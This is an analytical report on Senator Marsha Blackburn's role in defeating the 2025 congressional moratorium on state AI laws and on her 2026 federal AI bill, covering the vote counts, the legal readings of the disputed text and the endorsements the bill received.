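# Assessments of Marsha Blackburn's influence on US AI preemption politics

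## What did Marsha Blackburn do in the fight over state AI laws?

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has represented Tennessee in the United States Senate since 2019 and won election as the state's governor in November 2026. In June 2025 she played a prominent part in a dispute over whether Congress should stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. She first opposed the proposal, then negotiated a milder version with its main advocate, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. About a day later she abandoned that version and co-sponsored the amendment that removed the whole provision from a budget bill by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 she proposed her own federal AI law, which would override some state laws. Groups that follow AI policy disagree about how to judge this record, and much of the disagreement concerns three days of negotiation and a few lines of legislative text.

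Blackburn's interest in technology centers on two causes, the Nashville music industry and children's safety online. Before she held elected office, she ran Tennessee's Film, Entertainment, and Music Commission from 1995 to 1997, and songwriters and performers have been an important constituency for her since. With Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, she worked on the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that expanded online services' duty to report suspected child sexual abuse. In the Congress that opened in January 2025, she chaired two subcommittees relevant to AI policy, a Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, technology and data privacy, and a Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

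Discussions of Blackburn's position often refer to two federal bills and one state law. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), her bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, for instance in how they design their recommendation feeds. The Senate passed a version in 2024, but the House never voted on it and the bill expired when that Congress ended. The NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn also sponsors, would give people a federal right to act against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. Tennessee passed a similar law, the ELVIS Act, in 2024. It protects songwriters and performers against AI imitations, according to Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025). As a US senator, Blackburn had no vote on the ELVIS Act, but a federal ban on state AI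 laws might have applied to it.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. How much power states lose depends on how Congress writes the law.

If Congress required every chatbot to remind users under 18 every three hours that they are talking to a machine, the effect on state laws would depend on whether the rule was a floor or a ceiling. Under a floor, Tennessee could require a reminder every hour. Under a ceiling, it could not, and an hourly rule already on its books would become unenforceable. Companies that operate nationally tend to prefer ceilings because they can then build one product for the whole country, while state legislators tend to prefer floors.

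The 2025 proposal fitted neither model well, because it contained no federal rules for AI developers, on chatbots or anything else. States would have stopped enforcing their AI laws, leaving a gap for Congress to fill with any law it later passed. Supporters said the pause would make way for a national framework, but StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* pointed out that no such framework existed.

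### The moratorium and the money

The House of Representatives passed the first version in May 2025, as part of the tax and spending package that President Donald Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". It would have directly prohibited states from enforcing regulations on AI or automated decision technologies for ten years. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, described the exceptions as narrow. They covered measures that promote innovation, federal law, generally applicable law and some criminal provisions.

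The most important phrase there is "generally applicable." A state fraud statute that applies equally whether or not a swindler uses a chatbot is generally applicable and would have survived, but a statute written specifically for AI usually would not have.

The proposal ran into a procedural problem in the Senate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. The Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if they have little to do with federal spending or revenue, and a bare ban on state regulation has very little to do with either. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. Under the committee's text of 5 June 2025, which the advocacy group TCAI reproduced in full, a state would have to leave its AI laws unenforced for ten years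 to get its share of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for extending internet service. MLex reported that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule with the funding condition in place.

Late in June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such rules, asked Cruz to rewrite the language. StateScoop reported that he then replaced the threat to states' BEAD allotments with an offer of access to a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected on 25 June that the new language still put the full $42 billion at risk, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a committee release that gives her side. Five days later, Insurance Journal described the revised text as restricting access only to the new fund.

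The moratorium's strength would have depended on how much money was at stake. The Senate version did not strictly preempt state laws, since a state could turn down the money and keep enforcing them. A large state with many AI laws might well have given up a slice of $500 million, but giving up its share of $42 billion would have been much harder. Later accounts often call the Senate provision a "ban", and for a state that needed the money it would have worked like one.

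Cruz was the ban's most visible champion, and the administration helped him. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that a single national standard was a matter of national security. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* reported that large technology companies had also pushed for the ban. Several policy institutes had too, including the free-market R Street Institute. These supporters argued that dozens of differing state laws would raise costs for American developers and slow them down in competition with China.

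Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who spoke against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the start of the Senate debate, according to Caitlin Andrews of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals (*US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). On 18 June she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee in an online discussion of the harms consumers might be exposed to under a ten-year pause. She also planned an amendment to strike the provision.

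### 29 June to 1 July 2025

On 29 June Blackburn announced an agreement with Cruz. Axios (2025) reported that her amendment was no longer under consideration. In a statement she said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws that protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

The Blackburn-Cruz compromise cut the moratorium from ten years to five and called it a "temporary pause". The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reports that a state would still have to accept the pause to get access to the $500 million. The compromise exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and rights of publicity, meaning a person's control over the commercial use of their name, image and voice. These exemptions closely matched Blackburn's two causes and, on their face, covered the ELVIS Act.

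A state law on one of the exempted subjects kept its protection only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics objected to this condition almost at once, chiefly because they thought it could undo the exemptions.

The ELVIS Act belonged on the list because it is a right-of-publicity law. But it deals specifically with AI imitation, so a company sued under it could have argued that it burdens AI tools disproportionately. The compromise did not define "undue" or "disproportionate", so much would have depended on how courts and federal officials interpreted those words. Axios described the language as requiring states to prove that their laws passed the test, which would have left states with the risk of that uncertainty.

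Supporters of the moratorium read the same words differently. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, the R Street Institute argued that the new list mostly spelled out what the exception for generally applicable law already covered. It doubted that the burden test would undercut the exemptions, and expected instead that states would stretch the exception to regulate AI under another name. The text allows either reading, and no court has had to choose between them because the compromise never became law.

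By Monday 30 June, Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had filed an amendment to remove the AI provision. Axios calculated that it would need four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. That night Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, less than 24 hours after agreeing to it by Andrews's count. Her statement thanked Cruz for his efforts but called the language unacceptable to the people who most needed protection, and said that Congress should first pass laws such as KOSA. A spokesperson confirmed that she now supported removing the provision. Asked about her withdrawal, Cruz told a reporter that "the night is young", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

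After withdrawing, Blackburn led the other side. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that she, Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, submitted an amendment on Monday evening to strike the moratorium. Cantwell's office described it as the same amendment Cantwell had already introduced with Markey. The legislative record lists Blackburn as the senator who proposed it on the floor. Its stated purpose, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), was "to strike the section relating to support for artificial intelligence", the moratorium's title since early June.

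The Senate was by then holding a "vote-a-rama", the long run of amendment votes before the final vote on a reconciliation bill. In a floor speech in the early hours of Tuesday 1 July, Blackburn said that the Senate "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". She named the NO FAKES Act among the bills it had failed to pass, and said that the states had acted where Congress had not.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote came at about 4:30 in the morning, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. Cruz voted for removal. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), citing Politico, reports that he had urged the chamber to take the provision out and blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of the deal.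 He also told senators that Trump had thought the compromise "a terrific agreement". Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had said over the weekend that he would not run again, cast the only vote against removal.

The House accepted the Senate's changes within days, and Trump signed the package on 4 July 2025 without the moratorium.

### After the vote

On 11 December 2025 Trump revived the effort to override state AI laws with an executive order. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. It also again used broadband money as leverage against states with onerous laws. An executive order cannot preempt state law on the president's authority alone, so Trump also asked White House advisers to prepare legislation for Congress, with an exception for state laws on child safety.

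Blackburn published a summary of her own proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the same month. It combined preemption of some state laws with federal protections for children and creators. In March 2026 she released the text as a discussion draft, which senators use to get comments before formally introducing a bill. The White House also published its framework for federal AI legislation that month.

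By then she was also running for governor, having announced her campaign in August 2025, five weeks after the moratorium vote. A year later she won the Republican primary with 43.4 percent against two main rivals. The general election on 3 November 2026 was closer than usual for a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn won with 45.5 percent, to 43 percent for the Democrat Jerri Green, a Memphis city council member, and 9.3 percent for an independent (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*). The Associated Press called the race at 12:43 the next morning (*Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee*, 2026).

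Blackburn takes office as governor on 16 January 2027. (The Tennessee reporter Adam Friedman gave the date as 17 January, but that is a Sunday, and the state's recent inaugurations have fallen on Saturdays.) She must give up her Senate seat to do so, and her federal AI bill will then need another senator to sponsor it. If she resigns before her inauguration, the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, will choose her successor, but she has said she intends to make the choice herself. *How Tennessee would replace Marsha Blackburn in the US Senate* (Friedman 2026) cites a constitutional scholar who said this would be unprecedented in the state.

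## Did Blackburn defeat the 2025 moratorium?

Blackburn probably did more than any other senator to defeat the moratorium, although a day earlier she had given it its best chance of passing. Whether it would have survived without her depends on how one or two Republican senators would have voted in a close contest, which the lopsided final tally doesn't show.

Some accounts treat Blackburn as decisive. Chow (2025), in *Marsha Blackburn*, a profile for TIME's list of influential people in AI, wrote that the provision became "politically untenable" without her vote. The RIAA (2025), the trade association of the American record labels, credited Blackburn and Cantwell with "driving" the result. Blackburn's office went further in *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), which included a statement from Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, praising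 her "unwavering commitment" to the role of the states, but did not mention the compromise she had briefly accepted.

Others shared the credit more widely. EPIC thanked Markey, Blackburn, Cantwell and Collins. Gordoni's *Parents and Online Safety Experts Rejoice After Senate Strikes This AI Proposal* reports that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt thanked the same four, along with youth groups and tens of thousands of parents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) did not name her. In *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, MacKenzie instead pointed to the scale of the campaign, in which ARI had helped to organize one coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators, and to gather over 25,000 petitions. Axios also attributed the defeat to heavy opposition from governors, attorneys general, unions and religious groups, though it called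 Blackburn the loudest Republican opponent.

Public thanks are weak evidence of influence, and the vote count is a better test. Advocacy groups have good reason to flatter senators whose help they will need again, and to tell their donors that campaigning works.

### The arithmetic

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47. A tied vote defeats an amendment unless the vice president breaks the tie in its favor, and the administration backed the moratorium. Opponents therefore needed 51 votes, including at least four from Republicans.

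On 27 June, two days before the compromise, The Texas Tribune (2025) listed four Republicans among the provision's most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn had just written to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to object to it, in a letter that Hawley also signed. If all the Democrats had voted with them, the four would have given the opponents exactly enough votes for a majority, but the opponents lost that majority when Blackburn made her deal with Cruz.

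| Republicans voting to strike | Total with 47 Democrats | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Johnson (before the deal) | 51 | Moratorium removed |
| Hawley, Paul, Johnson (Blackburn keeps the deal) | 50 | Moratorium survives |
| Hawley, Paul, Johnson, Collins (Blackburn keeps the deal) | 51 | Moratorium removed |
| Hawley, Paul, Collins (Blackburn and Johnson accept the deal) | 50 | Moratorium survives |

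Vote counts for the night of 30 June differ over Johnson. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, an article for The Verge, added Blackburn, Hawley and Paul to the Democrats and got a 50–50 deadlock, which Collins then broke. By that count, the amendment would have failed without Blackburn. But Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, lists Johnson among the rebels, and if he was still one of them that night, the amendment would have had enough votes with Collins and without Blackburn. Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) also thanks two more Republicans, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Roger Marshall of Kansas, for their leadership. It is unclear when either of them decided how to vote.

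A vote count probably understates her importance. Because she had been the most prominent Republican critic, other Republicans took her acceptance of the deal as a sign that the problem had been solved. Nguyen reports that on Monday morning even the populist right assumed so. Blackburn's withdrawal removed that assurance, and her sponsorship let Republicans vote to strike the moratorium without simply backing a Democratic amendment. By Nguyen's account, Collins signed on after Blackburn had changed sides. Cruz, who had good reason to resent her, said the deal could have "passed easily" had she kept to it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*. The IAPP's *A view from DC* also said the dispute between the two senators appeared to have derailed the provision.

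How much credit Blackburn deserves depends on the starting point. The moratorium's opponents nominally had 51 votes on Friday, lost them on Sunday when she made the deal, and regained them on Monday when she dropped it. Compared with Friday, she had only restored the votes that her deal had lost them.

Even 51 votes against the moratorium might not have kept it out of the bill. Opponents told the newsletter Obsolete that they feared Thune would restore it through a "wraparound" amendment, a final package of the majority's priorities that often passes on party lines (*Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*). If Cruz had won in the Senate, the moratorium might still have failed in the House, which had passed its version of the budget bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, had said she would oppose the bill if it came back with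 the moratorium. She might have given way under pressure from Trump, but the House could have defeated the moratorium without Blackburn.

### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

Many people took the final vote as a true measure of opposition to the moratorium. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Route Fifty that the vote reflected "just how unpopular" the moratorium was among voters and state leaders.

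Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported the moratorium, gave a different explanation. His account appears in *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who follows AI risk closely. According to Chilson, Blackburn's reversal threw the Republican senators into disarray just before they had to pass the whole budget bill. To reunite them, their leaders arranged for everyone to vote for removal. The planned vote was 100 to 0, a margin so implausible that nobody would think it showed how senators really felt about the moratorium, but Tillis, who had played little part in the dispute, voted no. Chilson called the result "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents.

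Chilson was on the losing side and had an interest in presenting the defeat as narrow, since a narrow defeat is easier to recover from, but the account fits the other evidence well. Cruz's own vote for removal is hard to explain as an expression of his views. Common Sense Media, which was on the winning side, also said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. And although fifty-two Republicans voted for removal, the accounts cited here name only ten Republican senators as opponents or doubters, including John Cornyn of Texas, Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida, who had expressed concerns without committing themselves.

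Mowshowitz accepted Chilson's account but added that leaders stage a unanimous vote only when they know they have lost, so some real movement away from the moratorium must have come first. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbied against the moratorium, similarly told Woolf that by about one in the morning everyone had realized "the votes weren't there". The true margin that night was probably a handful of votes, which makes a single prominent defection look more important than it would in a landslide.

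### The ELVIS Act and the attack on the compromise

Blackburn's opposition had always been conditional. Days before the deal, she privately sent Cruz a proposal for a two-year pause that would have exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, civil liability rules and laws on children's safety online, according to Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025). Cruz thought the ELVIS Act did not need an exemption, and told Privacy Daily that the ten-year text did not affect it "in any way" (*Cruz Says AI Moratorium Wont Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025). Blackburn got her exemptions on 29 June, but they were subject to the burden test, and her usual allies came out against the deal within hours.

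The legal argument behind their attack came from *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a commentary that the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published at 9:55 that Sunday evening. To illustrate the argument, suppose Tennessee accepted the federal money and then tried to enforce the ELVIS Act against a company whose software clones singers' voices.

The state would cite the exemption for likeness laws, and the company would cite the burden test. Tennessee might then argue that the test applied only to the last exemption listed, the common law, which is the body of rules built up through judges' decisions. Arnold and Bullock thought this reading would probably fail. A comma separated the test from the list, which suggested that it governed every item. It would also be strange to worry that the common law, which is general by nature, singles out AI, when a statute like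 the ELVIS Act plainly could.

The case would depend on whether the burden was disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock thought it probably was, since AI companies would bear nearly all of the ELVIS Act's effect. PYMNTS noted that the act amended an older right-of-publicity law, so Tennessee could defend the statute as a whole as a general one. But the company would be challenging the new provisions, which cover AI voice cloning. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely go unprotected. Even if a court disagreed, they expected companies to be able to sue to block enforcement, so Tennessee would have to win a lawsuit before it could enforce its law.

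Chilson disputed this in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, arguing that the longer list of exemptions made those laws more likely to survive. The list may have helped, since a court would hesitate to read the burden test in a way that made the named exemptions meaningless. But a serious risk of losing that one Tennessee law was bad enough for Blackburn, who had entered the negotiations largely to protect it.

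On Monday 30 June, advocacy groups took the argument to Senate leaders. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects their statements. The coalition of more than 130 organizations wrote that many recent state laws "burden AI systems by design", because legislators passed them to address problems AI created. ARI warned that the loophole would catch "even the ELVIS Act". The AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, thought the deal was worse than the original in one respect, because even the common law would now have to pass the burden test. Songwriters of North America called the provision "far too tech industry-friendly".

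The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed any moratorium on state AI laws while Congress had passed no comprehensive AI rules, so better drafting of the exemptions would not have ended its opposition.

Common Sense Media (2025), which rates films and apps for families and lobbies on children's safety, had worked with Blackburn and Cruz for years. On Monday it complained that they had written the new language without its input, and urged senators to reject the text. EPIC (2025) opposed the deal the same day. Both groups thanked Blackburn on Tuesday for voting to remove the text, which was consistent with their view that it would fail children and artists.

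### Bannon and Davis

Several reporters credited her reversal to two men outside the Senate, Steve Bannon and Mike Davis. Bannon, a former Trump adviser, hosts *War Room*, a podcast popular with Trump's populist supporters. Davis is a lawyer who runs the Article III Project, a conservative advocacy group.

Nguyen gives the most detailed account. At 8 a.m. on Monday, Davis called Bannon, said the compromise was worse than the original and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show. By Davis's count, listeners then contacted senators' offices 9,000 times. Bannon also called Blackburn and told her that his audience would back her if she withdrew. By 2 p.m., lobbyists were hearing that she would try to strip the provision. At about 6 p.m., Bannon announced on air that she had changed sides, two hours before she confirmed it. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Davis and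 Bannon were responsible for the whole outcome.

Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. His early announcement proves that they were in close contact, but not that he changed her mind. The "semi-truck sized" loophole that Davis and Bannon described on the show, in the protections for children and creators, was also an argument that the Institute for Law & AI had published the night before. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes the two campaigns as running side by side on Monday and credits both. That seems the most plausible account. The lawyers and advocacy groups gave Blackburn a reason to think that the deal did not deliver what she had negotiated for, while Bannon offered her protection from her own party's anger.

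The two men may have mattered more at the White House. Trump had approved the compromise, and a public statement from him could have won back Republican support. Davis told the AP that he had texted Trump directly and advised him to stay neutral, against pressure from Lutnick and from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI (AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)). Nguyen reports that lobbyists expected a statement at one in the morning, but it never came. Davis is the main source for his own influence, but Trump did stay silent, and Blackburn had no control over that.

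### The AI safety verdict and the state laws

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI were glad that the moratorium failed but uneasy about how it happened. Mowshowitz wrote that Blackburn was, as always, "focusing on the wrong threats", such as child safety, but was "right on the money about the logic of a moratorium". He agreed that if Congress cannot act, it should not stop the states from acting. He added that Congress could override a bad state law later, so it did not need to block them all in advance. But he noted that hardly anyone in the debate had mentioned the dangers that concerned him most.

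Transformer argued that Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium as long as she believed it spared children and artists, and that she backed out when she learned it might not. The newsletter said the proposal would probably have passed if it had covered only state laws on extreme risks.

Chow wrote in TIME that New York's RAISE Act and similar proposals in California, which regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, owed their existence "in no small part" to Blackburn's defiance of her party. That claim looks strange, because New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, while the moratorium was still pending, and the deal that Blackburn accepted on 29 June contained no exemption for laws of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law that September, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, after negotiating a weaker version that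 cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

New York could also have afforded to ignore the moratorium. Its share of the entire $42.5 billion broadband program equaled 0.3 percent of the state budget, by Obsolete's figures, and turning down a share of the new $500 million fund would have cost it far less. California was probably in a similar position. Montana was due to receive about as much broadband money as New York, but that equaled 22 percent of Montana's budget. States like Montana would have found the federal offer much harder to refuse, so the moratorium's defeat probably protected their freedom to regulate AI more than New York's or California's.

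## Why did child-safety, artists' and AI safety groups back her federal bill, and did it move Congress?

Several groups that had opposed the 2025 moratorium endorsed Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, although it too would override some state laws. They backed it because it included federal rules they had wanted for years, while the moratorium had offered them nothing and her compromise with Cruz had offered only exemptions. The bill helped make her the White House's main partner in talks on preemption in mid-2026. But by September other senators were running the Senate's talks on the most powerful models, and Congress had passed no federal AI standard by the November election.

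### What the bill would do

Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft has 291 pages and 17 titles, many taken from existing bills. She organized it around the "4 Cs" of children, creators, conservatives and communities, a phrase Mike Davis had coined.

Blackburn promised "one federal rulebook", but the draft would leave many state laws in force. It expressly preserves every generally applicable law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Some of the draft's titles also set their own preemption rules. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), for example, would set only minimum requirements, so states could go beyond its rule that platforms let users switch off a personalized feed.

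State laws on the dangers of advanced AI looked less secure. In *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, Lennett (2026) thought the bill's preemption language could override them, and read its federal testing program as an attempt to reassure legislators worried about that.

Besides KOSA, the draft's child-safety titles include the GUARD Act, which would require chatbot providers to verify users' ages and keep minors away from "AI companions". A company whose chatbot solicited sexual conduct from minors or encouraged suicide or violence could be fined up to $100,000 per offense.

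The draft also gives chatbot developers a duty of care toward users of every age. If a chatbot encouraged someone with an eating disorder to stop eating, the legal question would be whether the developer could have foreseen such conversations and whether reasonable design would have prevented them. The Federal Trade Commission would set minimum safeguards. A separate title would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private individuals sue developers over defective AI systems. Businesses that substantially modify a system or deliberately misuse it could also be liable.

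Blackburn's position on Section 230 hardened between versions. Her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed only modest changes, such as requiring online services to tell users about parental controls. The March draft would end Section 230's liability shield two years after enactment, using a bill by Senator Lindsey Graham, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

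The draft's central provision for creators declares that copying protected works to train AI is not fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a license. If a company built a model by distillation, which means training it on another model's output, the law would presume that the new model contained copyrighted material unless the company showed otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence." Copyright owners who swore to a good-faith belief that a developer had used their work could subpoena the developer's training records. The draft also includes the NO FAKES Act, which would make people and companies liable for distributing unauthorized digital replicas, and platforms liable for knowingly hosting them.

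The draft would create a program in the Department of Energy to evaluate the most advanced models. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her office's summary, says the program would test systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control or use as a weapon. The summary mentions no power to block a model's release. Other parts of the draft would require audits for political bias and quarterly reports on jobs lost to AI.

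### The endorsements of April 2026

On 22 April, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), which lists 22 organizations and a former FBI agent as supporters of the bill. However, their own statements vary a good deal in how strongly they support it. Since her staff chose what to publish, the list probably shows each group's most favorable comments.

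Ten of the organizations represent creators or copyright owners, and they had the most to gain. The Nashville Songwriters Association International urged Congress to adopt what it called a "landmark bill". The Authors Guild asked Congress to advance the bill because it would give writers legal certainty. The RIAA praised the protections against voice clones and unlicensed training, and said courts had already made clear that protection from unlicensed training was required.

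The courts had not made this clear. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2025 ruling that the AI company Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its storage of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled that case for $1.5 billion, but the ruling on training favored the developers. This explains the labels' enthusiasm better than the RIAA's statement does, because an act of Congress would have settled in their favor a question they might lose in court.

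ParentsSOS, a group of parents who have lost children to online harms, fully supported the bill. Its co-founder Maurine Molak, whose son David died at 16, called KOSA the "gold standard" and said that combining it with protections against AI would be a "game changer". The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, was more measured. Its senior fellow Daniel Cochrane called the bill "a great start" and said it was the most comprehensive AI proposal yet to reach Congress.

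The AI safety groups were more guarded still:

- Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI called the provisions on model evaluation, accountability and the workforce "a strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation", and hoped to strengthen the bill.
- Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI praised Blackburn for taking AI's national security stakes seriously, but did not ask Congress to pass anything.
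- Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed a framework that put families and workers first, and did not mention catastrophic risk.
- Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network came closest to a safety argument for the bill itself. He valued the Energy Department's tests because he expected AI systems that far exceed human abilities.

Their caution makes sense if Lennett was right about preemption. These groups would have given up existing state laws, such as New York's RAISE Act, for a federal program that Congress might weaken considerably. Praising a discussion draft committed them to little and probably helped them be heard in the negotiations.

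Davis endorsed the bill without reservation and called on Congress to pass it. He presented it as the way to carry out Trump's policy, with one national framework that would also protect conservatives and pay artists. His statement is identical to the one Blackburn's office published in December, before she proposed ending Section 230. Steve Bannon, the only other endorser in December, is not on the April list.

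The list also omits several of her allies from the 2025 vote who had attacked the compromise: Common Sense Media, EPIC, the AFL-CIO and Songwriters of North America. It ends with "and more", so a missing name does not prove that a group opposed the bill. But the bill was built around children's safety, and her staff would surely have named Common Sense Media if they could.

### The free-speech objections and Blackburn's reply

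KOSA passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but stalled in the House over First Amendment concerns, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union have opposed it for years, mainly because they worry about how platforms would react to the risk of being sued. For example, a support forum for teenagers with eating disorders may help most of its readers and harm a few. A company that faces penalties for the harm but gets no credit for the help has good reason to hide or delete the whole forum, even though every post is lawful.

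Age verification raises a different problem, because a service must check adults' ages too in order to identify minors. A student group made this argument against a Texas law that requires app stores to verify ages. Lau and colleagues report that the Supreme Court let Texas enforce the law while the case continued, without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

Ending Section 230 would extend the pressure to remove speech far beyond children's services. A local newspaper with a comments page or a restaurant review site could face lawsuits over what its users wrote. Large platforms could afford the lawyers and moderators, but many small ones would probably close their comments. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objected on free-speech grounds to the smaller package that Blackburn negotiated in June. It argued that preemption on those terms would be a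 "Pyrrhic victory" and advised the White House to walk away.

Blackburn answered the free-speech argument in an April interview with the conservative news site The Daily Signal, saying that protecting children "is not an infringement of free speech" (Mitchell, 2026, *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*). She pointed to recent cases in New Mexico and Los Angeles in which courts had found that social media companies harmed children's mental health, and said the courts had now recognized the need for safety by design.

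Her reply is strongest for features such as endless scrolling, which a platform can change without removing anyone's post, and weaker for recommendation feeds, which largely work by choosing which speech people see. The cases concerned harm the companies had done, so they do not settle whether a federal duty of care would be constitutional. Protecting children is also a weak reason to end Section 230 for sites that children rarely use. Senators of both parties seemed hesitant about full repeal at a hearing on the day she released the draft.

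### Blackburn and the White House

In the same interview, Blackburn said that Trump had specifically asked her to write the bill. She called it "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee", but also a starting point. A source told Axios that she had worked with the White House on the draft, which gives some support to her claim about Trump's request (*Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*). But the White House published its own framework two days after her draft, and the two differed on points that mattered a great deal to her supporters.

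| Subject | Blackburn's draft | White House framework |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Spares generally applicable laws; KOSA sets a floor | Overrides AI laws that impose "undue burdens"; bars states from regulating AI development; spares generally applicable laws |
| Children | Puts a duty of care on platforms and chatbot developers | Relies more on tools for parents, along with age checks and safety features |
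| AI training on copyrighted work | Declares that it is not fair use | Leaves the question to the courts, but considers training lawful |

The two documents overlapped on protecting children, digital replicas and shielding households from data centers' electricity costs. These were already common themes in Republican AI policy, so this does not show that the White House took them from her. The phrase "undue burdens" recalls the burden test that had helped end her compromise with Cruz.

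The evidence for her influence is better from June, when the White House was negotiating a deal to support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification in exchange for the preemption of some state AI laws. Her own spokesperson told Axios that she was leading the talks, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also judged that her support, which the White House had lacked before, would be key to passing a bill. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, called her the White House's "dance partner" and thought the role made some sense for the "primary blocker" of the last moratorium. Both accounts credit Blackburn herself, and they suggest that her reversal in 2025 meant the White House had to offer more for preemption, because it was now discussing whole federal laws, whereas Cruz had offered her exemptions.

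The package was much smaller than the bill her supporters had endorsed in April. Neither Axios nor *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the copyright rule, the end of Section 230 or the Energy Department's testing program as part of the package. Artists would still have gained the NO FAKES Act, but the AI safety groups would have lost the provision Colson had praised most.

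Child-safety groups worried about what they would have to give up. Blackburn said that preemption would reach only matters covered by the child-safety bills in the package, but at a White House briefing for advocates, officials discussed overriding all state protections for children on social media, along with state versions of the GUARD Act. A White House official said afterwards that the White House had no position on these proposals. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the package would block state AI regulation for three years, but Stan appears to have confused it with a House bill for which Axios reported that term.

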